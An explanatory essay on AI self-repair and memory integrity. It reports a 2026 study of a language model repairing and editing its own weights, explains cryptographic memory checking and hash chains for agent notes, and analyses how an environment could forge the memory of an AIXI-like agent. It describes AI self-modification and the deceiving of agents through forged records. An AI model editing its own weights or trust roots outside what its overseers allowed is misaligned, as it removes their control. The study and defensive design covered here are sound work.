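Fan, He and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) that a language model had found and repaired damage in a copy of its own weights. The model was Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights and 64 layers. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one of layer 30's output matrices with random numbers.

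They chose the strength of this noise in advance. Noise with a spread 20 times that of the original weights left accuracy on easy problems at 70.8%, and 60 times left it at 66.7%, both close to the undamaged model's 69.8%. At 200 times, the copy solved nothing, so they used that strength.

An undamaged version of the model then worked on the copy. It was told that some values were corrupt, but not which ones or what had happened to them. It could write programs to read and change the copy's weights, examine the copy's internal activity, and run the copy on practice problems with known answers, but it could not train the copy. Its tools returned only the damaged weights. Nothing blocked it from reading other files, but none of its programs opened the original weights.

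The model first found that the copy's activity grew sharply from layer to layer, and tentatively traced the fault to the earliest layers. Its first edits did not help. It then wrote a program to compute the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight size in each output matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and no higher than 162.3 in any other matrix. The model capped every weight in the layer 30 matrix at 15 times the median and, on the assumption that the damage was widespread, did the same to 19 matrices in the early layers. It tested the edit on practice problems, dropped a further change that made the results worse, and submitted the rest.

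The repaired copy solved 33.0% of 200 new mathematics problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When Fan and colleagues applied only the model's change to layer 30, the copy solved 55.0%. The model had therefore found the right matrix, but its unnecessary changes elsewhere lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points.

The full repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on text. Across six image benchmarks, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. On one benchmark, which involves clicking the right place on a screen, accuracy rose from zero to 89%, 4 points below the undamaged model.

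Smaller models from the same family failed at the same task.

| Model | Undamaged | Damaged copy | After the repair attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 9.0% | 0.0% | no edit |
| 4B | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 9B | 47.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 27B | 58.5% | 0.0% | 33.0% |

Nearly all of the 2B model's programs crashed. The 4B model identified layer 21 as damaged, but the damage was in layer 15. The 9B model's program printed the spread of the damaged matrix, which revealed the fault because it was about eight times that of any other matrix, but the model did not mention it. Each model had only one repair session, so the comparison shows that the 27B model can repair the damage, but not how often it would succeed or how large a model must be to do so.

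The repair did not restore any of the original values in the eight rows, and the new rows were no more similar to the old ones than random numbers would be. The cap had shrunk the noise until its largest value was about ten times the original spread, and in the earlier test, noise of 20 times the spread had done little harm. The model evidently could do mathematics without whatever those rows had stored. If the original rows had helped the model recall the K20's pressure, the repair would not have restored that fact, and a mathematics test would not have shown the loss.

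Fan and colleagues also let the 27B model edit its own undamaged weights to improve its accuracy. In eight sessions, when the model wanted to keep an edit, the researchers' software tested it on problems hidden from the model, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew from the other five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The 9B model, which worked without this hidden test, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. An agent that wrongly believes it is damaged could seriously harm itself by attempting a repair.

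### Could a damaged model diagnose itself?

The repair experiment does not answer this question, because an undamaged model did the reasoning. The damaged copy solved no problems and wrote mostly broken text, so it could hardly have carried out the session itself. The undamaged model was also told in its instructions that there was damage to find. A heating assistant with a fault in its weights would have to reason with those weights, and it would not be told about the fault.

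In practice, a developer who has an undamaged model to do the repair also has the original weights and can copy them back. Fan and colleagues gave the model no tool for accessing those weights, so that the task would test repair. Self-repair would be most useful when no clean copy exists, and then the damaged model or another model has to make the repair.

A proper test would run the whole session on the damaged weights. The damage would have to be weak enough that the model could still write programs but strong enough to harm some other ability. For this model, that probably means noise between 60 and 200 times the original spread, or damage elsewhere in the network. Fan and colleagues suggest that future work vary the location, type and strength of the damage.

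The instructions should ask for a routine inspection without mentioning a fault, and half of the sessions should use undamaged weights, as in Ferrara's sham runs. The researchers could then measure how often the model falsely reports damage and whether it "repairs" undamaged weights. They should score detection, location and repair separately, and have an undamaged model inspect the same copies to measure how much the damage impairs the search.

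The test should also include damage that leaves no outliers. The 27B model found its fault with one simple statistic, which a short program could calculate for every matrix without a language model. Shuffling the values within the eight rows, instead of replacing them, would leave the largest weight and the median unchanged, so the statistic would not detect the damage.

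## How much trusted memory does a guaranteed check need?

The checks described so far catch only some kinds of damage. Cryptographic checks can catch almost all of it, even when it comes from an adversary who knows how the check works. If the adversary's computing power is limited, 32 bytes of trusted memory are enough to check a store of any practical size. But these checks guarantee only that the contents match what the user last wrote, and a learning system needs more than that.

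### The memory-checking problem

In 1991, Manuel Blum and colleagues described a user who keeps a large amount of data on a server that may be faulty or hostile. The user also has a small memory that the server cannot reach. A program called a memory checker sits between the user and the server. When the user asks to store or retrieve a value at an address, the checker makes its own requests to the server to carry out the command. For each retrieval, it must return the value last stored at that address or report a fault.

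In *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*, Naor and Rothblum require a checker to meet two conditions. If the server answers honestly, the checker must return the right value at least 95% of the time. If the server answers dishonestly, the checker may report a fault or still work out the right value, but the chance that it returns a wrong value must be at most 5%. Both conditions must hold for every sequence of commands, so a single adversary chooses the commands and controls the server. The adversary sees every request the checker makes, but not the checker's trusted memory.

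A checker that meets these conditions is an online checker, because it catches a wrong answer before the user receives it. An offline checker can wait until the end of a long sequence of commands, and need only report that an error occurred somewhere. Neither kind can recover lost data. Dwork, Naor and colleagues add in *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?* that the guarantee ends once the checker first reports a fault.

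The problem is trivial if the trusted memory is as large as the data, since the user can keep the data there. The interesting question is how small the trusted memory can be, and how much the checker must then read for each command.

### Hash trees

Suppose the heating firm has become a national chain and rents a server for 1,048,576 (2²⁰) customer notes of one kilobyte each. It could protect them with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a hash that looks unrelated. There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash. Two different files with the same hash are called a collision, and the method is secure only if nobody can find one.

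Keeping a separate hash of every note would take about 34 megabytes of trusted memory. One hash of the whole store would take only 32 bytes, but the checker would have to read the full gigabyte to check a single note. A hash tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s, avoids both costs. For four notes with hashes h₁ to h₄, it is

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that two hashes are joined end to end. Only the root goes into trusted memory. To prove that note 3 is unchanged, the server sends the note together with h₄ and h₁₂. The checker hashes the note to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the root. A server that altered the note could reach the same root only by finding a collision along the way.

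With 2²⁰ notes, the tree has 20 levels, so the server sends 20 neighbouring hashes, or 640 bytes, and the checker calculates 21 hashes. The rest of the tree, about 67 megabytes, is stored on the untrusted server.

When a note changes, the checker first verifies the old note in the usual way. It then combines the new note's hash with the same 20 neighbouring hashes to get the new root, which replaces the old one in trusted memory. The first step is necessary because it also checks the neighbouring hashes. Without it, the server could replace one of them with the hash of a forged note, which would then pass later checks against the new root.

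*Offline Authentication of Untrusted Storage* (Clarke, Gassend and colleagues, 2002) cites several earlier systems that use such trees to verify data on untrusted storage.

### Old versions that still pass

Instead of using a tree, the checker could keep a secret key in trusted memory and store a tag beside each note, calculated from the key, the address and the note's text. A server without the key cannot produce a valid tag for a forged note, and each check takes only one request.

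But when Mrs Okafor got a new boiler in July, the firm replaced its May note, which said she had a K20. If the server returns the May note with its May tag, the note still passes because the tag is genuine. Security researchers call this a replay attack (unrelated to replay in training). A hash tree detects it because the root in trusted memory changed in July, while the May note and its neighbouring hashes produce the May root.

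This works only if the root is current. Suppose the firm also kept the root on the server, with a digital signature to show it was authentic. The server could return the May note, the May hashes and the signed May root, and they would all match. The signature would prove that the firm had once approved that root, but not that it was the latest.

Dwork and colleagues describe a tree that uses counts to catch old versions. Each note has a count of how many times the user has written to it, and each point higher up has the sum of the counts directly below it. The root's count is kept in trusted memory. If the user has written to four notes 3, 1, 2 and 2 times, the two points above them have counts of 4 and 4, and the root has 8. If the server returns an earlier version of the first note, with a count of 2, it must also return an earlier version of the point above it, with a count of 3, so that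 the sums match. The total is then 7, which doesn't match the 8 in trusted memory. Secret tags on the counts stop the server from making up false ones that add up to 8.

### An adversary with unlimited computing power

Someone with unlimited computing power could defeat a hash tree by trying possible notes until one had the right hash. To resist such an adversary, the checker needs secrets that no calculation can reveal. Naor and Rothblum describe a scheme in which the checker divides the data into chunks and picks a hash function at random from a suitable family. It keeps the function secret in trusted memory, along with a very short hash of each chunk. Computing power doesn't help an adversary find a collision if the adversary doesn't know which function the checker picked.

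If each note is one chunk and each hash is five bits long, the firm needs about 655 kilobytes of trusted memory, and an altered note has roughly a 1 in 32 chance of passing. Larger chunks need fewer hashes but make every check longer. Naor and Rothblum prove that no online checker can do much better:

s × q ≥ c · n

Here s is the number of trusted bits, q is the number of bits read per check, n is the number of bits in the store, and c is a constant. With 32 trusted bytes, checking one note in the firm's store would require reading about 4 megabytes, ignoring c. With the hash tree, the check reads less than 2 kilobytes, including the note.

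The proof turns a memory checker into a way of comparing two files. Alice and Bob each have a file of n bits, and each sends a single message to Carol, who has to decide whether the files are the same. Alice and Bob cannot talk to each other or share random numbers. In one method, both encode their files so that the encoded versions of any two different files differ in many places, then write the result as a rectangular grid. Alice sends a random row, Bob sends a random column, and Carol compares the bit where they cross. A few repetitions make the answer reliable. The length of a row times the length of a column is the size of the grid, and László Babai and Peter Kimmel proved that no method can make the product of the two message lengths much smaller than n.

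Now suppose Alice stores her file using a memory checker and sends Carol the s bits of trusted memory. Bob prepares the server's data for his own file and sends Carol the q bits that the checker would read. Carol then runs the check. If the files differ, it is as if an adversary had swapped one for the other, so a good checker must report a fault. Carol can therefore compare the files, so s × q must be at least of order n.

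Bob's one difficulty is that the choice of bits may depend on secrets in the trusted memory. Naor and Rothblum show that an adversary with unlimited computing power can learn to predict the choice by watching enough checks, though the prediction may take an enormous amount of computation.

### What cheaper checks assume

Whether a realistic adversary could make the same prediction depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Blum and colleagues showed that if such functions exist, a checker can work with a short key in trusted memory and a number of requests that grows only as log n. Naor and Rothblum proved that any checker that beats their limit by a large enough constant factor, even if it is secure only against realistic adversaries, implies that one-way functions exist. Strictly, their proof gives functions that are hard to reverse for infinitely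 many input lengths, though perhaps not for all.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. That problem was still open in late November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026). The article quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha as saying that if P equals NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. An Anthropic model had just proved the algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that this leaves the original question unanswered. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that one-way functions exist, because a one-way function must be hard to reverse on typical inputs, not just the worst ones.

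People trust a particular hash function because years of attacks on it have failed. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 steps, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer steps. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the attacks to 37 steps, after the record had stood at 31 for more than a decade. The remaining margin is smaller but still wide.

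The limit for unlimited adversaries also assumes ordinary computers. Carol's comparison needs exponentially less communication with quantum messages, and van Dam and Yuan (2009), in *Quantum Online Memory Checking*, used this to design a checker whose number of trusted quantum bits grows only as log n. However, the server would have to answer quantum queries, and the checker would have to re-encode the whole store after every change.

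### How many requests each check needs

A tree with more branches at each point has fewer levels. If the server stores neighbouring hashes together, the checker can fetch each level in one request. The choices for the firm's 2²⁰ notes include the following.

| Branches at each point | Requests per check | Hashes received | Bytes of hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 640 |
| 16 | 5 | 75 | 2,400 |
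| 32 | 4 | 124 | 3,968 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,046 | 65,472 |

A cleverer design might conceivably need only three short requests, however large the store. Dwork and colleagues ruled this out for checkers that always read the same locations for a given address. Checkers that choose locations at random, or in response to what they have just read, remained an open question until Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, proved a limit for every online design:

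p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q)

Here p is the number of trusted bits, q is now the number of requests per command, and O(q) means at most a constant times q. The proof assumes that each location on the server is small, since otherwise a single request could fetch the whole store. If the trusted memory is much smaller than the data, the number of requests must grow at least as fast as log n / log log n. This is between 4 and 5 for a million entries and between 7 and 8 for a trillion. Because the constant is unknown, these figures show how slowly the number of requests grows, but not the actual number. In existing designs it grows at the same rate, so only the constant remains unsettled.

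The proof shows that a checker that made too few requests could compress random data, which is impossible. In the simplest case, from Dwork and colleagues, the checker makes one request per entry and each entry has its own location. Alice wants to send Bob n random bits. They start with identical copies of a store of zeros. Alice uses the checker to write a 1 wherever her data has a 1, then sends Bob only the trusted memory.

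Bob runs the checker with Alice's new trusted memory and his old store, and asks for every entry. Where Alice's bit is 0, nothing at that location has changed, so the checker has to return 0. Where her bit is 1, Bob's copy is out of date, so the checker has to return 1 or report a fault, and Bob writes down a 1 in either case. He recovers all n bits from the trusted memory, which must therefore be about as large as the data.

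In a tree, every write changes the root and the points just below it, so nearly all of Bob's checks would fail. Boyle and colleagues avoid this by having Alice also send the current contents of the few locations that the checker reads most often. If the checker makes too few requests per command, most of Bob's other requests avoid every location Alice has changed, and he recovers more bits than she sent.

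A developer can still choose whether reads or writes need more accesses. With 32 branches, one of Dwork and colleagues' designs accesses about 128 points in the tree when it writes and only 4 when it reads, which would suit notes that an assistant reads on every job but seldom changes. Another design makes writes the lighter operation. Boyle and colleagues proved that if the number of requests per read stays constant as the store grows, the number per write must grow as a power of n. They could prove the reverse, that a constant number of requests per write forces many requests per read, only for checkers that use fixed locations.

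### Checking afterwards

Offline checkers avoid the growing overhead per command. The checker numbers each item it writes, and whenever it reads an item, it writes the value back under a new number. Trusted memory holds the latest number and two running hashes, one of everything written and the other of everything read. At the end, the checker reads the whole store once more. If the server has always returned what was last written, the checker has now read each item it wrote exactly once, and the hashes match.

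Suppose the checker writes "K20" as item 1. In July it reads item 1 and writes "new boiler" as item 2. In August the server wrongly returns item 1 again, and the checker writes "K20" back as item 3, which it reads at the end. It has written items 1, 2 and 3 but read items 1, 1 and 3, so the hashes differ. (The checker also rejects any item with a number it has not yet used.)

The running hashes must not depend on the order of the items. Clarke, Gassend and colleagues developed such hashes for use against active attackers, and updating them takes only a few simple operations. Blum and colleagues' original checker had to read the whole store at the end, which is wasteful after a short sequence of commands. Dwork and colleagues removed that overhead, so the average number of requests per command stays constant for sequences of any length.

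Offline checks can work even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, but they need about log n trusted bits to check n bits of data. A counting argument shows why in the simple case where the server holds only the file. A trusted memory of s bits has 2^s possible states, and because the checker makes random choices, each file leads to each state with some probability. Any two files must give noticeably different lists of probabilities, or the checker could not detect a swap. There are 2ⁿ possible files, and that many lists can differ noticeably only if each has at least on the order of n entries. Each list has 2^s entries, so s must be at least about log n, which is roughly 30 bits for a billion-bit file.

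The disadvantage is the delay. In August, the technician sets out with parts for a K20, and the firm learns only at the end of the month that some note was wrong.

### Valid codes for the wrong file

Error-correcting codes need no trusted memory, but they don't escape these limits, because they work only when a limited number of bits are wrong. An adversary who controls the server can change all of them. In the Hamming code described earlier, 0110011 stands for the data 1011. If an intruder overwrites it with 0100101, every parity check passes, because that is the correct code for 0101. Naor and Rothblum make the same point about much stronger codes, where the altered store may be far from the original but still be a perfect encoding of a different file.

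Codes are useful in combination with a secret. Suppose the developer pays a provider to store the May model, 16 gigabytes of weights, and wants to check that the whole file is still there without downloading it. Checking 60 random pieces out of a million would almost certainly miss a single altered piece. Naor and Rothblum solve this by encoding the file so that the developer can recover it even if an adversary alters up to 5% of its positions, then attaching a secret-key tag to each position. If the adversary alters more than 5%, the chance that 60 random positions include an altered one is at least 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

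Naor and Rothblum call this an authenticator, and very similar schemes are called proofs of retrievability. The code in their example doubles the size of the file. The developer also needs a new key for each version of the model, or the provider could pass the test with an older version.

### What a hash shows about a learning system

Hashes work well for a frozen copy of the weights. If the developer divides the 16-gigabyte May model into 2²⁰ pieces of about 15 kilobytes and builds a hash tree over them, the 32-byte root is enough to verify any piece as it loads. The frozen copies and answer keys in earlier sections can therefore sit on ordinary disks, and only their roots need special protection. The firm still needs a good copy somewhere, because a hash can show that the answer key has changed but cannot restore it.

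The same method gives no useful information during an update. A memory checker treats every value that the user stores as correct, and in the June update, the user is the training program. If training replaces the K20's pressure with a wrong figure, the checker will protect the wrong figure. Comparing the May and June weights could not separate good learning from damage. Comparing their hashes reveals even less, since the hashes differ whether training changed one weight or all of them.

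The developer could record how an update happened by saving hashes of the old weights, the training data, the program and the new weights. Anyone who repeated the training and got the same final hash would have good evidence that no intruder or isolated hardware fault had interfered. This would require a second training run, and it would work only if the arithmetic came out identically both times. A matching hash still would not show whether the update had preserved the K20's pressure.

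An agent's notes offer a better opportunity, because the agent can keep a log to which it only ever adds entries. No legitimate step changes an old entry, so any change to one is corruption, and a hash can detect it. The log can be a chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(entryᵢ))

Each hash depends on all the entries before it, so the latest hash covers the whole history. If the assistant records every phone call in such a log and writes its summaries in a separate file, it can compare "prefers mornings" with the original words and see that the exception for dialysis has gone. If Mrs Okafor asks the firm to delete her medical details, the firm can remove the text of the entry but keep its hash, and the chain will still be verifiable. (Each entry should include some random characters, so that nobody can recover a short text by hashing guesses.)

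The log has the same weakness as a tree with an outdated root. An intruder can cut off the last hundred entries, and the remaining chain will look intact unless the checker knows the latest hash. The log also doesn't show that an entry is true, so it will preserve a poisoned note like any other entry.

Signing each entry shows which key approved it, but only if the signature scheme is secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that no production system used. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* reported in early December 2026 that nobody had broken the widely used 2048-bit RSA. A hash chain whose latest hash is in trusted memory reveals changes to old entries without signatures, so it would still do so if the signature scheme were broken.

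### Where an agent could keep the root

An agent has to protect only a 32-byte root, but most of the places it can write to are exposed to the damage it wants to detect. A root in the notes file is no safer than the notes. A root in the context window disappears when the conversation ends, and until then it sits beside emails and web pages that could contain a forged one. If the model learned the root in its weights, the next update could change it. A root computed from the weights cannot be stored in them, because storing it would change the weights and therefore the root.

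The application that carries out the agent's file requests is a better place to keep the root. It can calculate a new root after each authorised edit and store it where the agent has no access. This protects the notes from an intruder who reaches the disk, but not from one who takes over the application. Some computers also have a security chip with a counter that software can raise but never lower. If the application includes the count in each root and has the chip certify the current value, it can detect when an intruder restores an old root, because that root's count will be lower than the chip's.

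The firm could also send each new root to someone outside, such as the boiler manufacturer, or have a technician copy its 64 characters into a paper logbook. An intruder would then have to alter that record too. If the firm does this once a day, an intruder can still take a note written that morning and alter it before the next root is sent or copied.

The mathematical limits cover only memory, but the definition also requires the checker's program to run correctly. If the assistant's weights determine when a check runs or what happens after a fault, damage to those weights can defeat the check. The application should therefore run the check on every read and withhold any note that fails, whatever the assistant concludes.

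Somebody also has to be able to replace the root, because every legitimate change requires a new one. If the assistant can replace it, its bad summaries will pass the check along with its good ones. If only a manager can, the assistant cannot save anything new until the manager approves. The firm could let the assistant add to the log freely but require approval for changes to records where a mistake would be expensive, such as bank details.

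## Could a perfect reasoner detect a forged past?

The guaranteed checks in the previous section all depend on a little storage that an adversary cannot reach. An agent without such storage could still judge whether the past it remembers makes sense. To study the limits of reasoning alone, Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, considered an agent that has unlimited computing power but whose only record of its past is one the rest of the world can rewrite. Such an agent can prove that some records are forged, but it cannot detect every forgery.

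### A past supplied by the environment

The analysis starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ, which may include a reward. It considers every world that a computer program could simulate, discards those that conflict with its history, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, because the calculation never ends.

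AIXI normally has a perfect record of its history. In Orseau and Ring's version, the environment, meaning everything outside the agent's decision procedure, supplies the entire record afresh at every step:

mₜ₊₁ = oₜ

Here oₜ is the environment's latest output, and mₜ₊₁ is the memory from which the agent chooses its next action. An honest environment returns the old record with the latest action and observation added, while a dishonest one can return any record. The environment cannot change the agent's code, because Orseau and Ring wanted to study damage to memory separately.

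A record counts as true if it has one entry for every past step and each earlier record is the beginning of the next. Any other record is counterfeit. The agent cannot directly check whether its record meets this definition, because it sees only the current record.

### Recomputing past choices

Their first theorem relies on the code, which the environment cannot touch. A deterministic agent always makes the same choice from the same record, so it can start at the beginning and recompute every choice it should have made. If a recorded action differs from the recomputed one, the record is provably counterfeit. A record passes if

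recorded actions = π(recorded observations)

where π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines its actions.

Suppose an agent pushes a left lever (L) or a right lever (R), and a light comes on (1) or stays off (0). The agent starts with the left lever, then repeats its choice if the light comes on and switches if it doesn't. Its true history is L1 L0 R1 R1.

| Record | Recomputed actions | Result |
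|---|---|---|
| L1 L0 R1 R1 | L L R R | passes, true |
| L1 L1 R1 R1 | L L L L | fails, forged |
| L1 L1 L1 L0 | L L L L | passes, forged |

In the second record, the forger changed one light and left the actions unchanged, so the agent appears to have switched levers for no reason. The third record is wrong in every entry after the first, but it passes because the forger also worked out what the agent would have done.

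A forger can fool the agent even without knowing its rule. Orseau and Ring's second theorem uses an environment that leaves the record intact for N steps, then removes the last N/2 entries and changes the final remaining observation. With N = 4, the record L1 L0 R1 R1 becomes L1 L1. The check finds nothing wrong because the agent did take both actions and no later action in the record depends on the changed observation.

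The agent carries on from the false record, and four steps later the environment does the same again. After 1,000 steps, the environment has forged the record about 250 times, and the agent remembers only about 500 steps. The environment could also interrogate the agent this way, by showing it something, noting the response, erasing the exchange and trying something else. Orseau and Ring point out that the environment may learn more from the agent than the agent can detect.

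A trustworthy clock would expose this trick, because after four steps the record should have four entries. The clock is a very small trusted memory (20 bits are enough to count to a million), but it can only reveal that a record has the wrong length. A forger that keeps the length right has to fill in the missing actions, which usually requires knowing what the agent would have done.

### Which agents become predictable?

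The environments in these results are ordinary deterministic programs, and no program can predict everything an agent like AIXI would do. A forger therefore has to wait until the agent's behaviour settles into a pattern that a program can reproduce. Whether this happens depends on the agent's goal. Orseau and Ring give a result for each of three goals, but they call these "statements" and support them with arguments, not full proofs.

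A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the next observation. In a deterministic world it makes only a limited number of mistakes, after which no action can improve its score and it may, for example, choose the same one forever. Suppose one world always shows 0 and another always shows 1, and that by some step T the agent has settled down in both. A third environment imitates the first world for T steps, then gives the agent the complete record of a life in the second. At the next step it gives the agent the record of a life in the first, and it keeps alternating between the two.

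Such an environment exists because its program can store the finite list of the first T actions in each life, and the later actions follow a computable pattern. The agent's whole remembered past changes at every step, but the agent never finds a fault because every record has the right length and the right actions.

Reward-seeking agents such as AIXI are vulnerable for a similar reason. Orseau had already shown that they stop exploring in some environments, and then their behaviour becomes computable too. Designers can make such an agent explore more, but it still has to spend most of its time collecting rewards. Orseau and Ring argue that the same method works if a forger can predict when the agent will be collecting rewards.

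A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can forge this agent's record only a finite number of times while keeping the length and actions right. Their argument relies on showing that no program can always predict the agent's next action. If a program could, one could describe a second world that matches the true one whenever the agent takes the predicted action and differs whenever it doesn't. The agent would never take an unpredicted action, so it would never tell the two worlds apart. This contradicts Orseau's earlier proof that the agent eventually distinguishes between such worlds.

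Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in this argument. A forger might not need to predict anything if it could transform a genuine record into a different one that still passes, for instance by swapping all the 0s and 1s. That swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but they do not rule out every other transformation.

Even without the gap, the result gives limited protection. The number of forgeries can be finite but still large, and a single one could replace the agent's whole past. The argument also requires that the forger be unable to compute the agent's choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a real environment may contain other agents like AIXI, which would make it no longer computable in the required sense. A forger as powerful as the knowledge-seeking agent might be able to calculate its choices.

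Noise is another difficulty. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says that this version of the agent works only in deterministic worlds. In a world with randomness, it may mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a later version that seeks information about which world it is in, but Orseau and Ring's argument was not about that agent.

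### Why encryption is not enough

An agent might try to encrypt its history so that nobody could write a convincing replacement. Orseau and Ring reply that this could work, at best, only if the agent has some influence over what goes into its memory. In the world that always shows 0, for example, the agent cannot store an encrypted version of its observations.

The agent must also store the key somewhere. If the environment can read all of the agent's storage, it can read the key. In the interview, Orseau says that hiding information this way can only delay someone who is hacking the memory.

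Cryptographers consider a key secure if an adversary has only a tiny chance of guessing it. Orseau and Ring reach more pessimistic results because they ask whether any possible environment could deceive the agent, and some possible environment has the right key built in from the start.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers it more realistic to give the agent a small secure memory for authentication keys, much like the trusted memory in the previous section. The agent would then have a reason to protect the memory that holds the keys.

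### When random choices do better

Orseau and Ring's third theorem, which they do prove, concerns how well an agent can act when it cannot rely on its memory. They describe one simple environment in which every deterministic agent earns nothing:

1. After each of the first two steps, the environment replaces the agent's memory with the same fixed content, o₀, which carries a reward of 0. It keeps its own record of the agent's second action, a₂.
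2. At every later step, it compares the new action with a₂. If they match, it resets the memory to o₀ again. If they differ, it gives the agent a different memory, o₁, with a reward of 1.

A deterministic agent chooses a₂ whenever its memory is o₀. At the third step its memory is again o₀, so it chooses a₂ again, earns nothing and returns to o₀, and this repeats forever. With an intact memory, it could see that a₂ had failed and try another action. A trusted clock would also be enough here, because the agent could follow a rule such as "left at step two, right afterwards".

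An agent that picks uniformly at random from |A| possible actions will sometimes choose one other than a₂ and earn a reward. Orseau and Ring give its average reward as 1/|A|, and Hibbard repeats the figure. But under the rules they describe, only one action out of |A| goes unrewarded, so the average should be 1 − 1/|A|. The two figures agree when there are two actions, but with ten they are 0.1 and 0.9. The theorem holds either way, because it only requires an average above zero.

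An agent needs very little randomness in this environment. Suppose it pushes left 99% of the time and right 1% of the time when its memory is o₀, but always pushes right when its memory is o₁. It will almost certainly push left at step two. Eventually it will push right, receive o₁, and then earn a reward at every step. Its long-run average reward is about 0.995, allowing for the 1% of cases in which it pushes right at step two.

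Hibbard compares the theorem to matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player with a fixed rule loses every round once the opponent can predict it, but a player who chooses at random wins half the time on average. In Hibbard's simulations, players used tables to learn each other's behaviour, and a player's table grew after a win and shrank after a loss. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources. More frequent random choices could keep the contest stable.

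He also suggests that an agent might suspect an opponent is predicting its choices if its model of the world implies that it will lose whichever action it takes. The agent in Orseau and Ring's environment could not collect this evidence, because each loss wipes its memory.

Deterministic agents have limits even when their memories are intact. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a proof by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance in every environment in the long run. Kim and Lee's agent therefore takes random actions at a fixed rate. Knowing the rules in advance would let a deterministic agent do as well as possible in an ordinary environment, but it would not help in Orseau and Ring's, where the agent would still have to make the same choice every time its memory was o₀.

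### Weighing where a memory came from

The agents in the first two theorems and the three statements assume that their records are accurate. They could use the consistency check but would have no reason to. Orseau and Ring also describe an agent that knows the environment can write anything into its memory. It does not know what it did before, or even how many steps have passed. It can only infer which environments could have produced its current memory and how likely each one is.

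This leads to a circular problem. To choose an action, the agent has to predict what it will do at the next step. At that step it will again have only a memory of uncertain origin, so it will have to consider every past that could have led there, including its own choices in that past. Orseau and Ring avoid the circle by treating all possible action sequences as equally likely. The probability of a memory m is then

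ρ*(m) = Σ_q w_q · Σ_t (γₜ/Γ) · sₜ(q, m)

Here w_q is the prior weight of environment q, which is higher for simpler environments. The discount γₜ gives more weight to earlier steps, and Γ is the sum of the discounts. sₜ(q, m) is the share of action sequences of length t after which q produces the memory m.

Suppose the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and finds ten ones in its memory. Three environments could explain this. For simplicity, assume that they have the same prior weight, w, and that step ten has 1% of the total time weight.

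| Environment | What it puts in memory | Contribution to ρ*(m) |
|---|---|---|
| Static | ten ones at every step | w |
| Counter | one more 1 at each step | 0.01w |
| Copycat | the agent's own actions so far | about 0.00001w |

The static environment produces this memory at every step, whatever the agent does. The counter produces it only at step ten. The copycat also produces it only at step ten, and only if the agent chose 1 every time, which is one of 1,024 possible sequences. The agent should therefore be about 99% sure that its memory is a fixed text unrelated to its past. This conclusion is formally similar to the sceptical idea that the world began a moment ago with false memories in place.

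Averaging over all action sequences ignores what the agent knows about itself. If the agent's code always chose 1, the copycat would be certain to produce ten ones at step ten, and it would contribute as much as the counter. The consistency check uses this kind of knowledge, but Orseau and Ring give it up here to avoid circularity.

The result also depends on how time steps are weighted. Early steps must get more weight for the sum to be finite, but this makes the agent believe it is probably young. Orseau and Ring suggest other weightings and conclude there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

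### When learning has changed the policy

AIXI learns only by applying a fixed policy to a longer record, so it can always recompute an old choice by applying that policy to the part of the record before that choice. The heating assistant also learns through changes to its weights, so its policy in June is different from its policy in May.

If an assistant checks its records by recomputing its old answers with its current weights, it is testing whether the past agrees with its present beliefs. Suppose the notes record that in May the assistant told a technician that the K20 runs at 1.5 bar, but its June weights give 1.9 bar. The assistant will conclude that the true record is a forgery, and it will accept the record if an intruder changes it to 1.9 bar.

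To repeat its May choice properly, the assistant would need the May weights, the exact text in its context window at the time and a record of which version was running, all kept safe from the forger. A developer who can protect all of that could more easily protect a fingerprint of the original log.

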